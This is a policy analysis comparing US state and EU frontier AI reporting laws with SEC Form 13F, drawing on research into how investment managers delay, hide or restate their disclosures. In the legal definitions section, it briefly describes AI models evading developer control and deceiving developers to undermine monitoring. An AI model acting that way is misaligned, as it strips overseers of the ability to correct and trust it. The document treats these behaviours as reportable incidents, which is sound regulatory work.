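# How to design frontier AI reporting rules that resist selective and strategic disclosure

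## What do Form 13F and the frontier AI laws require?

Frontier AI reporting rules require companies that build the most capable AI models to give regulators or the public information such as how they test for dangerous abilities, what they found before releasing a model and what went wrong afterwards. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. None of these laws has much of a track record yet, but an older financial reporting rule does. It requires large investment managers to file Form 13F, a quarterly list of their US-listed shareholdings, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

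In August 1997 Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, filed a Form 13F that omitted its well-known stake of about 8% in Wells Fargo. It had reported the stake in a separate confidential filing, as the rules allowed. Investors who read the public form evidently took the omission for a sale, so the form misled them even if every entry in it was true. The bank's shares fell 5.8% in one hour. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, identify this episode as the reason SEC staff tightened the conditions for confidential filing in 1998.

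A reporting rule has to specify who files, what they report on, which facts they include, when the report is due, what the filer may withhold, and who checks it. The Wells Fargo case concerned what the filer may withhold, but any of the six can leave room for selective disclosure.

### Form 13F

Congress created the Form 13F filing duty in 1975, in Section 13(f) of the Securities Exchange Act, and the SEC adopted a rule implementing it in 1978. A manager must file if it has discretion over at least $100 million in covered securities, which are mostly listed shares, along with convertible bonds and options. Foreign managers are not exempt.

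Form 13F lists the manager's holdings on the last day of the quarter. It omits any position the manager buys and sells within the quarter. The form is due within 45 days of the quarter's end, so a reader in mid-August may be seeing holdings from 30 June.

A manager who wants to keep a position off the public form asks the SEC for confidential treatment. The request must describe the investment strategy behind each position and explain how disclosure would reveal that strategy and harm the manager's competitive standing. The manager may omit the position while the SEC decides. From 1999 to 2007, the period Agarwal and colleagues studied, a denial usually took two to twelve months. After a denial, the manager has six business days to file an amendment disclosing the position. After an approval, the manager can usually withhold the position for up to a year, and the SEC can extend that period.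 Even a denied request therefore delays disclosure, and some managers take advantage of this.

The SEC decides requests for confidential treatment, but no outside auditor has to sign the list of holdings. Overlapping rules give some protection. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company must also report the stake on Schedule 13D or 13G, which do not allow confidential treatment. Berkshire's 8% stake in Wells Fargo was large enough to require this. But Schedule 13G gave passive owners until 45 days after the end of the year to file, so a worried shareholder in August could not have used it to find out whether Berkshire had sold since the winter.

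### The state laws and the EU's rules

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that it put broad duties on developers without being specific enough. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it into line with California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaces the original article, so it is now the operative text. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety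 Measures Act*. Dunne (2026) reads the three laws as an apparently coordinated set.

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which are models that can do a wide range of tasks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how providers can meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

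| | California Legislature, SB 53 | New York State Senate, RAISE Act | Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| **Who files** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same two thresholds; academic research at accredited New York universities exempt | Same two thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties for "systemic risk" models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
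| **On what** | Models at release, internal use, critical safety incidents | Models at release, internal use, critical safety incidents | Models at release, internal use, critical safety incidents | Models placed on the market, serious incidents |
| **Which facts** | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk assessments, incident reports | The California list, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The California list, plus a statement of ownership and contacts and an audit report | Technical documentation, public summary of training content; under the Code, a safety framework and a model report |
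| **When** | Transparency report by release; internal-use summaries every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Transparency report by release; internal-use summaries every three months or as agreed with the state; incidents within 72 hours | Transparency report by release; internal-use summaries every three months or as agreed with the state; incidents within 72 hours; yearly audit | Notice within two weeks of reaching the systemic-risk threshold; under the Code, model report by market release and incidents within 2 to 15 days, by severity |
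| **What may be withheld** | Trade secrets, and matter touching cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same grounds | Same grounds, which also cover the published audit report | Regulators must keep confidential what they receive; under the Code, the public sees summaries at most |
| **Who checks** | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | New office in the Department of Financial Services; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Independent auditor, state emergency agency and Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | EU AI Office can demand documents and test models; fines up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

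American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and finds that each includes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It endorses mandated transparency as the starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Only California's law binds anyone in December 2026. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, since the developers they cover operate in all three states and across the country.

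The state laws sort developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold affects how much a developer must disclose. When a smaller developer releases a model, its transparency report needs seven items, none of which concerns danger: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The main civil penalties also apply only to large developers.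 Smaller developers must report critical safety incidents, but these laws don't fine them for failing to do so.

Each large developer writes its own safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its own models internally. New York requires the developer to describe these "in detail", a phrase missing from the California and Illinois laws. Once the company has published its framework, it must comply with it and can be penalized for a breach, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

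Two definitions govern much of the rest, and they are the same in all three states. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control. A critical safety incident is any one of four events:

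- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

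California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and the period can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The three state laws also differ in how much they let the developer decide. All three require large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Under California's SB 53, a developer can set a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the state in writing. New York's office has to agree to the change, and Illinois's wording also refers to the agency's agreement. New York and Illinois require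 large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and contact people, and both will publish a list of those who have filed, so outsiders will be able to notice if a company is missing. SB 53 has no such register.

The three laws have nearly identical secrecy rules. A developer can make redactions without prior approval, on the grounds in the table or where another law requires them. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go only to the state, which exempts them from public-records requests. The public gets an annual digest with names removed, due from January 2027 in California, from January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

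*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The statute develops disclosure much more fully than verification. State officials review incident reports, the Attorney General can sue, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers or violations, as does the Illinois act (New York's amended article has no such section). But SB 53 requires no audit and sets no routine for officials to inspect the unredacted text that a developer keeps. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor may see unredacted material, but the state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

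All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The word "misleading" might cover some reports in which every line is accurate, but no provision settles whether it would cover a permitted omission like the Wells Fargo one.

The European rules rely less on public scrutiny. A provider whose model reaches 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under the Code, the provider also sends that office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publishes summaries only where they help to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator therefore sees more than an American state official would, though outsiders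 may see less. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for certain other serious harms.

### The US federal position

No federal statute requires frontier developers to file reports of this kind. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, described Congress in June as stalled on AI rules while the states went ahead. Federal measures are mostly voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 provides for government access to models before release, but developers may decline. In September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's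 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

The accord is only a promise, so a company that breaks it faces no fine under it. But a state law, SB 53, prohibits developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and a developer that publicly misdescribed the controls it had promised at the White House might violate that law.

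This could change in either direction. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI, but also finds signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The state laws leave room for a federal rule. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York can let a developer meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting instead of their own, though New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its whole act only if the substitute includes comparable audits.

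### Informative reports and gameable rules

The provisions alone don't show whether the resulting reports will be worth reading. A report is informative if it changes what a reader should believe about risk, and a rule is gameable if a filer can comply with it while preventing that change.

The first definition concerns what readers should believe, which can differ from what they do believe. Berkshire's form changed what people believed about Wells Fargo, but a reader who knew that managers may omit positions while a request for confidential treatment is pending had much less reason to conclude that Berkshire had sold.

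A little arithmetic makes the point for AI. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer then files a report with nothing alarming in it. The value of that report depends on how often the developer of a dangerous model would have filed the same thing. If clean reports follow 90% of the time whether the model is safe or dangerous, the regulator should go on thinking 10%. Now suppose the rule is tight enough that a dangerous model yields a clean report only 30% of the time, while safe models still yield one 90% of the time. The chance of danger after a clean report is then

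(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.036,

or a little under 4%. The two reports could be identical word for word. What differs is how much the rule would have forced out of a developer with something to hide.

Parts of the state laws look weak on this test. A developer would report the same release date and supported languages whether its model was safe or dangerous. Summaries of risk assessments could be quite informative, but the assessments follow a framework that the developer wrote. A developer must report that a model deceived it only if the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer judges this first and is often the only one able to. The duty to send internal-use summaries covers "any assessment", so the number and depth of the assessments matter as much as the duty itself.

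A rule can be open to gaming even if no developer games it, and an honest company can file an informative report under a loose rule. But readers who cannot tell that company from a less honest rival have to discount both companies' reports.

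## How did investment managers use the gaps and the 45-day delay in Form 13F?

### What the form leaves out

Form 13F shows only part of a manager's position in a company. It lists the shares the manager owns and some options, but not short positions, in which the manager sells borrowed shares to profit if the price falls. It also omits most other derivatives, such as swaps, which are contracts that pay out according to a share's price without requiring either side to own the share. Positions that a manager opens and closes within a quarter don't appear either.

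An invented portfolio shows how much the list can differ from the manager's real position. Suppose Larch Capital owns $150 million of assorted listed shares, so it has to file. On 30 June it also holds three positions in a company called Alder.

| Larch's position in Alder | Size | On Form 13F? | Result if Alder's shares fall 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares owned | $50 million | Yes | Loses $5 million |
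| Shares borrowed and sold short | $60 million | No | Gains $6 million |
| Swap that pays out when the price falls | $20 million | No | Gains $2 million |
| **Net position** | **$30 million short** | | **Gains $3 million** |

Anyone who reads Larch's filing in August will see a shareholder with $50 million in Alder. Larch can vote those shares at Alder's next meeting, although it would profit if the company did badly. If Larch also bought $40 million of shares in a second company, Birch, in April and sold them 45 days later, Birch won't appear on the form. Every entry is correct, and Larch has broken no rule. A careful reader knows that Form 13F leaves out short positions, but can't tell which of Alder's listed shareholders, like Larch, would profit if the company did badly.

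The SEC's Inspector General criticized these omissions in 2010. Allen's *13F rulemaking petition*, which the New York Stock Exchange and two associations serving listed companies sent to the SEC around early 2024, quotes the Inspector General's warning that "the public cannot obtain a complete picture" while derivatives stay off the form. The Inspector General recommended adding derivatives and requiring managers to report their average holdings over the quarter. With averaging, Larch would have had to report about $20 million of Birch, since it held $40 million for roughly half of the quarter's 91 days. Some 14 years later, the petitioners were still asking the SEC to seek public comment on these ideas.

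### Rule 13f-2

In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act directed the SEC to require public disclosure of data on short sales. The SEC took until October 2023 to adopt Rule 13f-2, which would require managers to report short positions above set thresholds every month on a new Form SHO. The SEC would keep these reports confidential and publish only aggregate figures, as Regulatory and Compliance's *SEC Releases Statement on Short Sale and Securities Lending Rules* (2025) explains. The public would therefore learn how heavily managers as a group had bet against Alder, but only the SEC could see that Larch was one of them and compare its Form SHO with its Form 13F.

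No manager has had to file Form SHO yet. Industry groups challenged the rule in court shortly after its adoption. Morgan Lewis' *Short Sale Reporting on Form SHO Compliance Date Further Extended to 2028* (2025) reports their argument that the SEC had failed to assess the combined economic impact of this rule and a securities lending rule adopted the same day. In August 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit sent both rules back to the SEC for more economic analysis. The National Law Review reports that the court rejected the broad challenges to the agency's authority and did not strike the rules down.

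The SEC had already postponed the first filings to February 2026. In December 2025, the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2025) exempted managers again until January 2028, with the first reports due on 14 February of that year. Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, thought the agency could have quickly done the work the court required. FindKnowDo's *SEC Delays Compliance for Short Sale and Securities Lending Rules* quotes her complaint that the order "not so subtly signals that no one should even bother with implementation". The agenda that the SEC released in mid-2026 supports her complaint to some extent. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the agency is considering amendments to both rules to "reduce costs and burdens". Sixteen years after Congress called for the rule, it has not been repealed, but the SEC may cut it back before anyone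 complies with it.

### Trades made for the reporting date

Managers know the reporting date in advance, so they can make trades that improve how a portfolio looks on that date, a practice called window dressing. A manager who has had a poor quarter might sell the worst losers in the last days of June and buy shares that have already risen. Clients who see the list of holdings in August will think the manager picked winners, although the manager bought them too late to gain from the rise and may have sold them in July.

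The most detailed evidence concerns mutual funds, which publish their holdings under separate rules. *Window Dressing in Mutual Funds* (Agarwal, Gay and Ling, 2014) compared what each fund actually earned over a quarter with what it would have earned by holding its disclosed quarter-end portfolio throughout. If the listed shares rose 9% over the quarter and the fund made only 2%, it probably bought many of them late. A manager may honestly decide late in the quarter to buy shares that are rising, so such a gap isn't proof of window dressing. But the funds that looked most like window dressers had poor records, traded heavily and went on to do worse.

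Agarwal, Gay and Ling also explain why a manager would window dress when investors can see the fund's returns. The manager is betting that the fund will do well during the reporting delay. Investors see the holdings weeks after the quarter ends, when they also know how the fund has done since. If it has done well, the flattering holdings seem to confirm the manager's skill, and the fund attracts more money than funds that did not window dress. If it has done badly, investors distrust the list of holdings and the fund attracts less.

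Form 13F contains no returns, so a reader can't make the same comparison from the form alone, but there is evidence of a related practice among hedge funds that file it. *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2013) used the filings to identify the stocks that hedge funds held most heavily. The top quartile of these stocks had an abnormal return (one that standard risk factors do not explain) of 0.30% on the last day of the quarter, followed by a reversal of 0.25% the next day. Much of the rise came in the last minutes of trading, which suggests that some funds were buying more of what they already owned to push up the closing price. This makes a fund's reported returns look better, but it is not evidence that hedge funds swap losers for winners before they file.

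More frequent reporting dates would make both practices more expensive, because managers would have to repeat the trades each time. The SEC's 2024 amendments provided for monthly publication of mutual fund holdings, but its 2026 proposal, summarized in the National Law Review, would return to quarterly publication. The delay is 60 days in either case.

### How long managers wait

Managers can also choose when to file within the 45-day limit, and this choice is easier to study because the SEC's database records the date of every filing. *Why Do Institutions Delay Reporting Their Shareholdings?* (Christoffersen, Danesh and Musto, 2018) matched those dates to institutional managers' holdings from the start of 1999 to the third quarter of 2012, for a total of 116,902 quarterly observations. The paper counted only the first filing for each quarter, so its figures mostly exclude positions that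 managers disclosed later, after a request for secrecy.

The average manager filed 37 days after the quarter ended, with a standard deviation of 10 days. About 5% filed within two weeks, and 30% waited 45 days or longer. Half of the forms were in by day 43, and 83% were in by day 45. A manager can lawfully file a little after day 45 if the deadline falls on a weekend or holiday, but 2% of forms arrived after day 49, too late for a weekend or holiday to explain the delay.

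Christoffersen and colleagues conclude that managers delay filing strategically, rather than because they need 45 days to prepare an accurate list. If preparation time explained the delay, filing should have become faster as technology improved, but it became slower. Managers had filed 47% of forms by day 43 in 1999–2006, compared with 42% in 2007–2012.

Hedge funds filed later than other managers, which is more persuasive evidence of strategic delay than lateness alone, since people also leave their tax returns to the last week without any strategy. By day 40, hedge funds had filed 24% of their forms and other managers had filed half of theirs. On day 45, hedge funds filed 30% of their forms and other managers 16%. Over the whole period, the share of hedge funds that waited at least 45 days rose from around 30% to around 60%, while the share of other managers stayed near 25%.

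Part of that gap reflects other differences between the two groups, such as portfolio size and how much they trade. The authors estimate that being a hedge fund raised the chance of a delay of at least 45 days by about 2 percentage points before 2007 and 9 points afterwards, after adjusting for these differences and for whether the manager had waited that long in the previous quarter. Habit had a larger effect, since a manager who had waited that long in one quarter was about 41 points more likely to do so in the next.

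Managers with many stakes of between 4% and 5% of a company also filed later. These stakes fall just below the 5% threshold for Schedule 13D or 13G, so Form 13F may be the first public sign of them, and the manager has more to gain from filing it late.

### Copying, front-running and hidden votes

Christoffersen and colleagues tested three possible motives for waiting to file. A manager may want to stop other investors from copying its portfolio and benefiting from its research for free. It may worry about front-running, in which a trader guesses what the manager is about to buy or sell and trades first, leaving the manager with a worse price. Or it may want to hide its votes from a company whose shares it has bought, so that the company can't try to win it over before a shareholder meeting.

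Copying and front-running are hard to separate, since in both cases outsiders tend to buy what the manager has just bought. The first test therefore covered both together. Suppose Larch bought a million shares of a company in the spring and plans to buy another million in the summer. Early disclosure would hurt Larch, because other buyers would drive up the price. If Larch plans to sell in the summer instead, the higher price would help it. A manager that files strategically should therefore wait longer when it will trade in the same direction next quarter as it did last quarter. The test measured how closely each manager's trades in one quarter matched its trades in the next, across all its stocks. The match did not predict the delay for any type of manager.

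To isolate front-running, they looked at money flowing in and out of a manager's funds. When clients withdraw money, the manager has to sell shares, whatever it thinks of them. Knowing that such a sale is coming is useful to a front-runner, but of little use to someone copying the portfolio, whose own clients may not be withdrawing anything. Withdrawals should matter more than deposits, because a manager can put new money into almost any stock but can sell only what it already owns.

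The results fit this reasoning. Managers filed later after large flows in either direction, and the effect was stronger for withdrawals. It appeared only among index-like and other less active investors, whose trades are the easiest to predict. Large flows could also delay filing by giving the back office more trades to reconcile, but that would not obviously explain why the effect was stronger for withdrawals or absent among hedge funds.

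The paper concludes that managers delay filing to avoid front-running, but not to avoid copying. The conclusion about copying is less secure. The tests compare each manager with its own usual delay, so they detect managers who adjust the filing date to the circumstances of the quarter. They would miss a hedge fund that files on day 45 every quarter because it fears copying, and the strong effect of habit suggests that many managers do follow a fixed policy.

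For votes, the important date is the record date, when a company fixes the list of shareholders entitled to vote. Christoffersen and colleagues checked whether managers who already held a stock at the end of one quarter held more of it at the end of the next, with a record date in between. If they did, filing late kept the extra votes hidden for longer. The study ran this test separately for mergers, shareholder proposals, executive pay and other management proposals.

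Hedge funds that had bought more shares around a merger vote filed later, though mainly compared with funds that had sold. For the other votes, managers who had bought generally filed slightly later and those who had sold slightly earlier. These differences were statistically significant, but the authors call the effect small and doubt that hiding votes explains much of the strategic delay. In an earlier draft, Christoffersen, Danesh and Musto (2016) made the stronger claim that hedge funds and active managers delayed "much more" than passive institutions after adding to their holdings before votes on management proposals.

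The design may understate vote-hiding. A manager files one form for its whole portfolio, and portfolios in the largest fifth contained 762 different securities on average, so a single vote will rarely determine the filing date. The sample also leaves out any manager who held none of the stock at the start of the quarter, so it misses activists who build a new stake just before a vote, which are the investors companies worry about.

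### The dispute over a shorter deadline

That worry had led companies to seek a shorter deadline. On 1 February 2013, NYSE Euronext, which then ran the New York Stock Exchange, and the professional associations of corporate secretaries and investor relations officers petitioned the SEC to cut it from 45 days to two. They argued that modern technology made this feasible and that the change would stop new shareholders from concealing their ownership at key moments such as votes.

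The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds, objected that the delay protects funds and their investors from copiers and front-runners. It gave the example of a fund halfway through a large purchase when the quarter ends. If the fund had to disclose at once, traders would see the increase, guess that more buying was coming and buy first. The Investment Adviser Association raised similar concerns, and some institutions doubted they would have time to check their figures.

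The filing dates partly support the companies' case that managers could file sooner. Few managers can really need 45 days, since some filed within two weeks and delays grew even as the technology improved. Allen adds that one filing service charges only $125 a quarter. This evidence doesn't show that every manager could produce an accurate list in two days. The petitioners have since relaxed their request to five business days, as a first step.

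The industry can point to the filing delays that follow large flows, which suggest that managers of index-like portfolios take front-running seriously. If these managers had to file sooner, ordinary savers might bear some of the cost. But Christoffersen and colleagues measured how long managers wait, not what early disclosure would cost them, and they note that the delays do not prove that anyone would have traded ahead of the funds. The institute's own example was a fund halfway through a purchase. The data supported this reason for delay no better than they supported copying, because funds whose trades continued in the same direction did not file later.

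The earlier studies of copying reviewed in the paper disagree. Some found that the reporting delay makes it unprofitable to copy a fund, and others that copiers can beat the original after fees. Brown and Schwarz pointed out in a 2013 working paper that a hedge fund can also exploit its imitators by selling to them around the time its form appears.

Fund managers also read Form 13F filings. In a 2020 letter to the SEC that Allen cites, the Investment Company Institute called the data a "critical source" for funds that want to know whether activists are buying their shares. Like the companies in 2013, the institute wanted early warning of other investors' moves.

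A shorter deadline would help companies less than one might expect from the debate over it, because most of the wait comes from the quarterly schedule. Allen gives the example of a manager who buys 4.99% of a company on 2 January and need not report it until 15 May, 133 days later in an ordinary year. With a deadline of five business days, the stake would become public around 7 April, after about 95 days, and a two-day deadline would save only a few more days. The SEC can shorten the deadline on its own, but according to the petition, it could not require monthly filings without Congress.

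## How did investment managers use confidential treatment and later corrections?

Managers could keep a portfolio hidden for 45 days by filing on the last permitted day. Those who wanted more time could lawfully ask the SEC for confidential treatment of particular positions, or they could file wrong figures and correct them later. Knowingly filing wrong figures is illegal, but to an outsider it looks much like a clerical mistake.

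### Secrecy while the SEC decides

Once a manager requests confidential treatment for a position, it can leave that position off its Form 13F until the SEC denies the request or an approval expires. A Senate committee justified this exception in 1975 by arguing that revealing a manager's strategy would impede competition and could make markets more volatile. Agarwal and colleagues list risk arbitrage among the main strategies that the SEC accepts as a reason for secrecy. In risk arbitrage, a manager buys shares in a company that has received a takeover bid and profits if the deal closes and the share price rises to the offer.

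D. E. Shaw & Company, one of the largest hedge fund managers that trade on mathematical models, asked the SEC to keep all its holdings confidential. On 14 August 2007, the deadline for reporting its holdings of 30 June, it filed a blank Form 13F. It argued that imitators were copying its strategies or could trade ahead of its large positions. The SEC refused the request on 19 October. On 29 October, the last of the six business days allowed after a refusal, D. E. Shaw filed an amended form listing 3,991 positions worth $79 billion.

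The public therefore saw the June portfolio 121 days after the quarter ended instead of 45. By then the list was of limited use, since the form for the next quarter was due 16 days later. The SEC had already turned down similar but less sweeping requests from D. E. Shaw, so the firm can hardly have counted on approval, but the request still delayed disclosure by 76 days.

The request was extreme, but the delay was not unusual. Agarwal and colleagues collected 1,857 amendments that disclosed hidden positions between 1999 and 2007 and found that the SEC had refused the request in 17.4% of cases. Positions in refused requests stayed hidden for about as long as the others. One reason is that some managers disclosed before their permission ran out, presumably because they had finished trading. The other is that the SEC was slow to refuse requests, taking over a year on average at the start of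 the period and about nine months at the end.

The filings don't show which of the other 82.6% the SEC approved and which it had not decided by the time the requested period ran out. In both cases, the manager kept the information confidential for that period.

Repeated refusals did have consequences for managers. If the SEC had refused half of a hedge fund manager's past requests, it was 27 percentage points more likely to refuse the next one than it was for a similar manager with no refusals. Each past refusal also cut about ten days from the time the SEC took to refuse the same manager again. SEC staff said informally that repeat offenders could receive warnings and faster reviews.

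This seems to have worked on the most persistent applicants. D. E. Shaw had made 17 confidential filings in the period, and the SEC had refused every one. After the blank form, the firm made no requests for about a year. It then made three, each covering 23 stocks instead of hundreds or thousands, and the SEC quickly approved them all. Caxton, another large hedge fund manager, stopped asking after October 2005, when the SEC refused eight of its requests at once. Faster review removes the incentive to file a hopeless request, because a manager gains little more than a week of secrecy if the SEC refuses within a week. But the SEC applied the remedy only after years of refusals.

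### What managers hid

Agarwal and colleagues found that only 232 of 3,134 managers had used confidential treatment to hide holdings, after excluding filings with implausibly short or long delays. Hedge funds made up about 30% of all managers but 56% of the confidential filings. In quarters when they hid holdings, hedge fund managers hid an average of 34% of their portfolios by value, compared with 21% for investment companies and advisers and 11% for banks and insurers. The median for hedge funds was 24%, because a few managers that hid almost everything raised the average.

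Abuse was even more concentrated, with ten managers receiving 57% of all refusals. Berkshire Hathaway, the manager in the Wells Fargo case, was first on that list, with refusals for 72% of its 65 confidential filings. Chesapeake Partners applied most often, but only 6% of its 112 filings were refused, so heavy use of the exception was a poor sign of misuse.

Managers mostly hid stocks in which secrecy would help a buyer. The companies were smaller and followed by fewer analysts, and 7.5% had recently been takeover targets, compared with 4.1% for the stocks that hedge funds disclosed on time. In about 81% of hidden positions, the manager was adding to its stake. Hedge funds took 2.6 quarters on average to build a hidden position to its largest size, compared with 0.9 quarters for a disclosed one. Berkshire later built a $10.7 billion stake in IBM during two quarters of confidential treatment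 granted by the SEC, and revealed it in November 2011.

In *Why Do Hedge Funds Avoid Disclosure?*, Aragon, Hertzel and Shi (2013) also studied confidential filings and found that managers were more likely to request secrecy for illiquid positions, which are hard to trade without moving the price. These positions are the most exposed to front-running.

Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that managers were hiding embarrassing losses from their clients. Over the previous year, the hidden stocks had done slightly better than the disclosed ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. The hidden stocks were also more volatile. Some managers may therefore have wanted their portfolios to look safer than they were, or they may have been protecting private information, which tends to be most valuable for volatile stocks.

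Hedge funds had already sold 73% of the hidden positions by the time they disclosed them, so when a company's directors found a hedge fund's name in an amendment, the fund usually no longer held the company's shares.

### What secrecy was worth

Agarwal and colleagues compared the returns on each hedge fund's hidden stocks with those on its disclosed stocks over the same months. They adjusted for risk in two ways. One was a four-factor model, which removes the part of a return that reflects the overall market, company size, valuation and recent price trends. The other was to subtract the average return on stocks with similar size, valuation and price trends. Stocks that stayed hidden for twelve months outperformed the disclosed stocks by 5.2 percentage points a year on the four-factor model and by 7.5 points on the comparison with similar stocks.

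The advantage also appeared at shorter horizons, from two months upwards, and was statistically significant at all but one. The gain did not fade over a year, as it should have if the managers' own buying had only pushed prices up temporarily. The advantage did not depend on D. E. Shaw and Caxton, since leaving them out made the results slightly stronger. Aragon and colleagues also found positive abnormal returns on hidden positions.

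These returns show that managers chose to hide good investments, but not how much of the profit came from hiding them, because a good investment might have done nearly as well if disclosed. Refusals offer a better test, since they force managers to disclose at a time they did not choose. When the SEC refused a request quickly enough that the position was disclosed within 180 days of the quarter's end, the share price rose by 0.54% over the three days around the disclosure, 0.97% over five days and 1.19% over eleven. When managers disclosed after a similar delay without a refusal, there was no significant rise. Investors were evidently not just buying anything a hedge fund turned out to own, or prices would have risen in both cases.

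The effect is large enough to matter to a manager that is still buying. Suppose that Larch Capital, the invented manager with the position in Alder, has secretly bought half of a planned $200 million stake in another company. If a refusal of confidential treatment reveals the position and the price rises by 1%, Larch will pay about $1 million more for the second half, and more still if imitators push the price up further.

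It is harder to say whether the public loses from this secrecy, because the returns on hidden stocks measure only the filer's gain. Shareholders who sell to Larch while its buying is secret receive about $1 million less than they would have after disclosure, but Larch's clients, who may include pension savers, gain the same amount. Agarwal and colleagues add that if imitators could always profit immediately from a manager's research, managers would do less research and share prices would become less accurate. But with secrecy, a company and its other shareholders may go into a vote without knowing who owns the stock.

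Some managers have argued that they should not have to disclose at all. Philip Goldstein, an activist hedge fund manager, compared his holdings to the formula for Coca-Cola and said that compulsory disclosure violated the US Constitution by taking his property without compensation. He sought an exemption but failed to get one.

### Errors and corrections

A manager that finds an error in its Form 13F must correct it promptly by filing a restatement. The manager needs no permission and usually gives no reason. For a manager that wants to hide a purchase, a deliberate error therefore has advantages over a request for confidential treatment, as long as nobody can prove the error was deliberate.

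*Do Hedge Funds Strategically Misreport Their Holdings?* (Cao, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hedge fund could hide its purchases and correct the record later. The fund learns something favorable about a company in June and starts buying. When its form is due in mid-August, it is still buying, so it reports too few shares or none. In September the news comes out, or the fund completes its purchase, and it files a restatement. The restatement may also benefit the fund if imitators then buy the stock and push up the price.

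The paper covers the filings of 1,550 hedge fund companies between 1999 and 2018. About 40% restated at least one form to correct it, while only 5% made a confidential filing. The numbers of restatements (2,043) and confidential filings (2,051) were nearly equal, but the average restatement changed 72 holdings and the average confidential filing revealed 24. Restatements were therefore the larger source of late information, whatever the reasons for them.

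Many restatements were plainly innocent. The study excluded 337 that were filed within five days of the original form, and another 264 that fixed obvious technical faults, such as swapping the columns for the number of shares and their value. That left 1,442 whose purpose was unclear.

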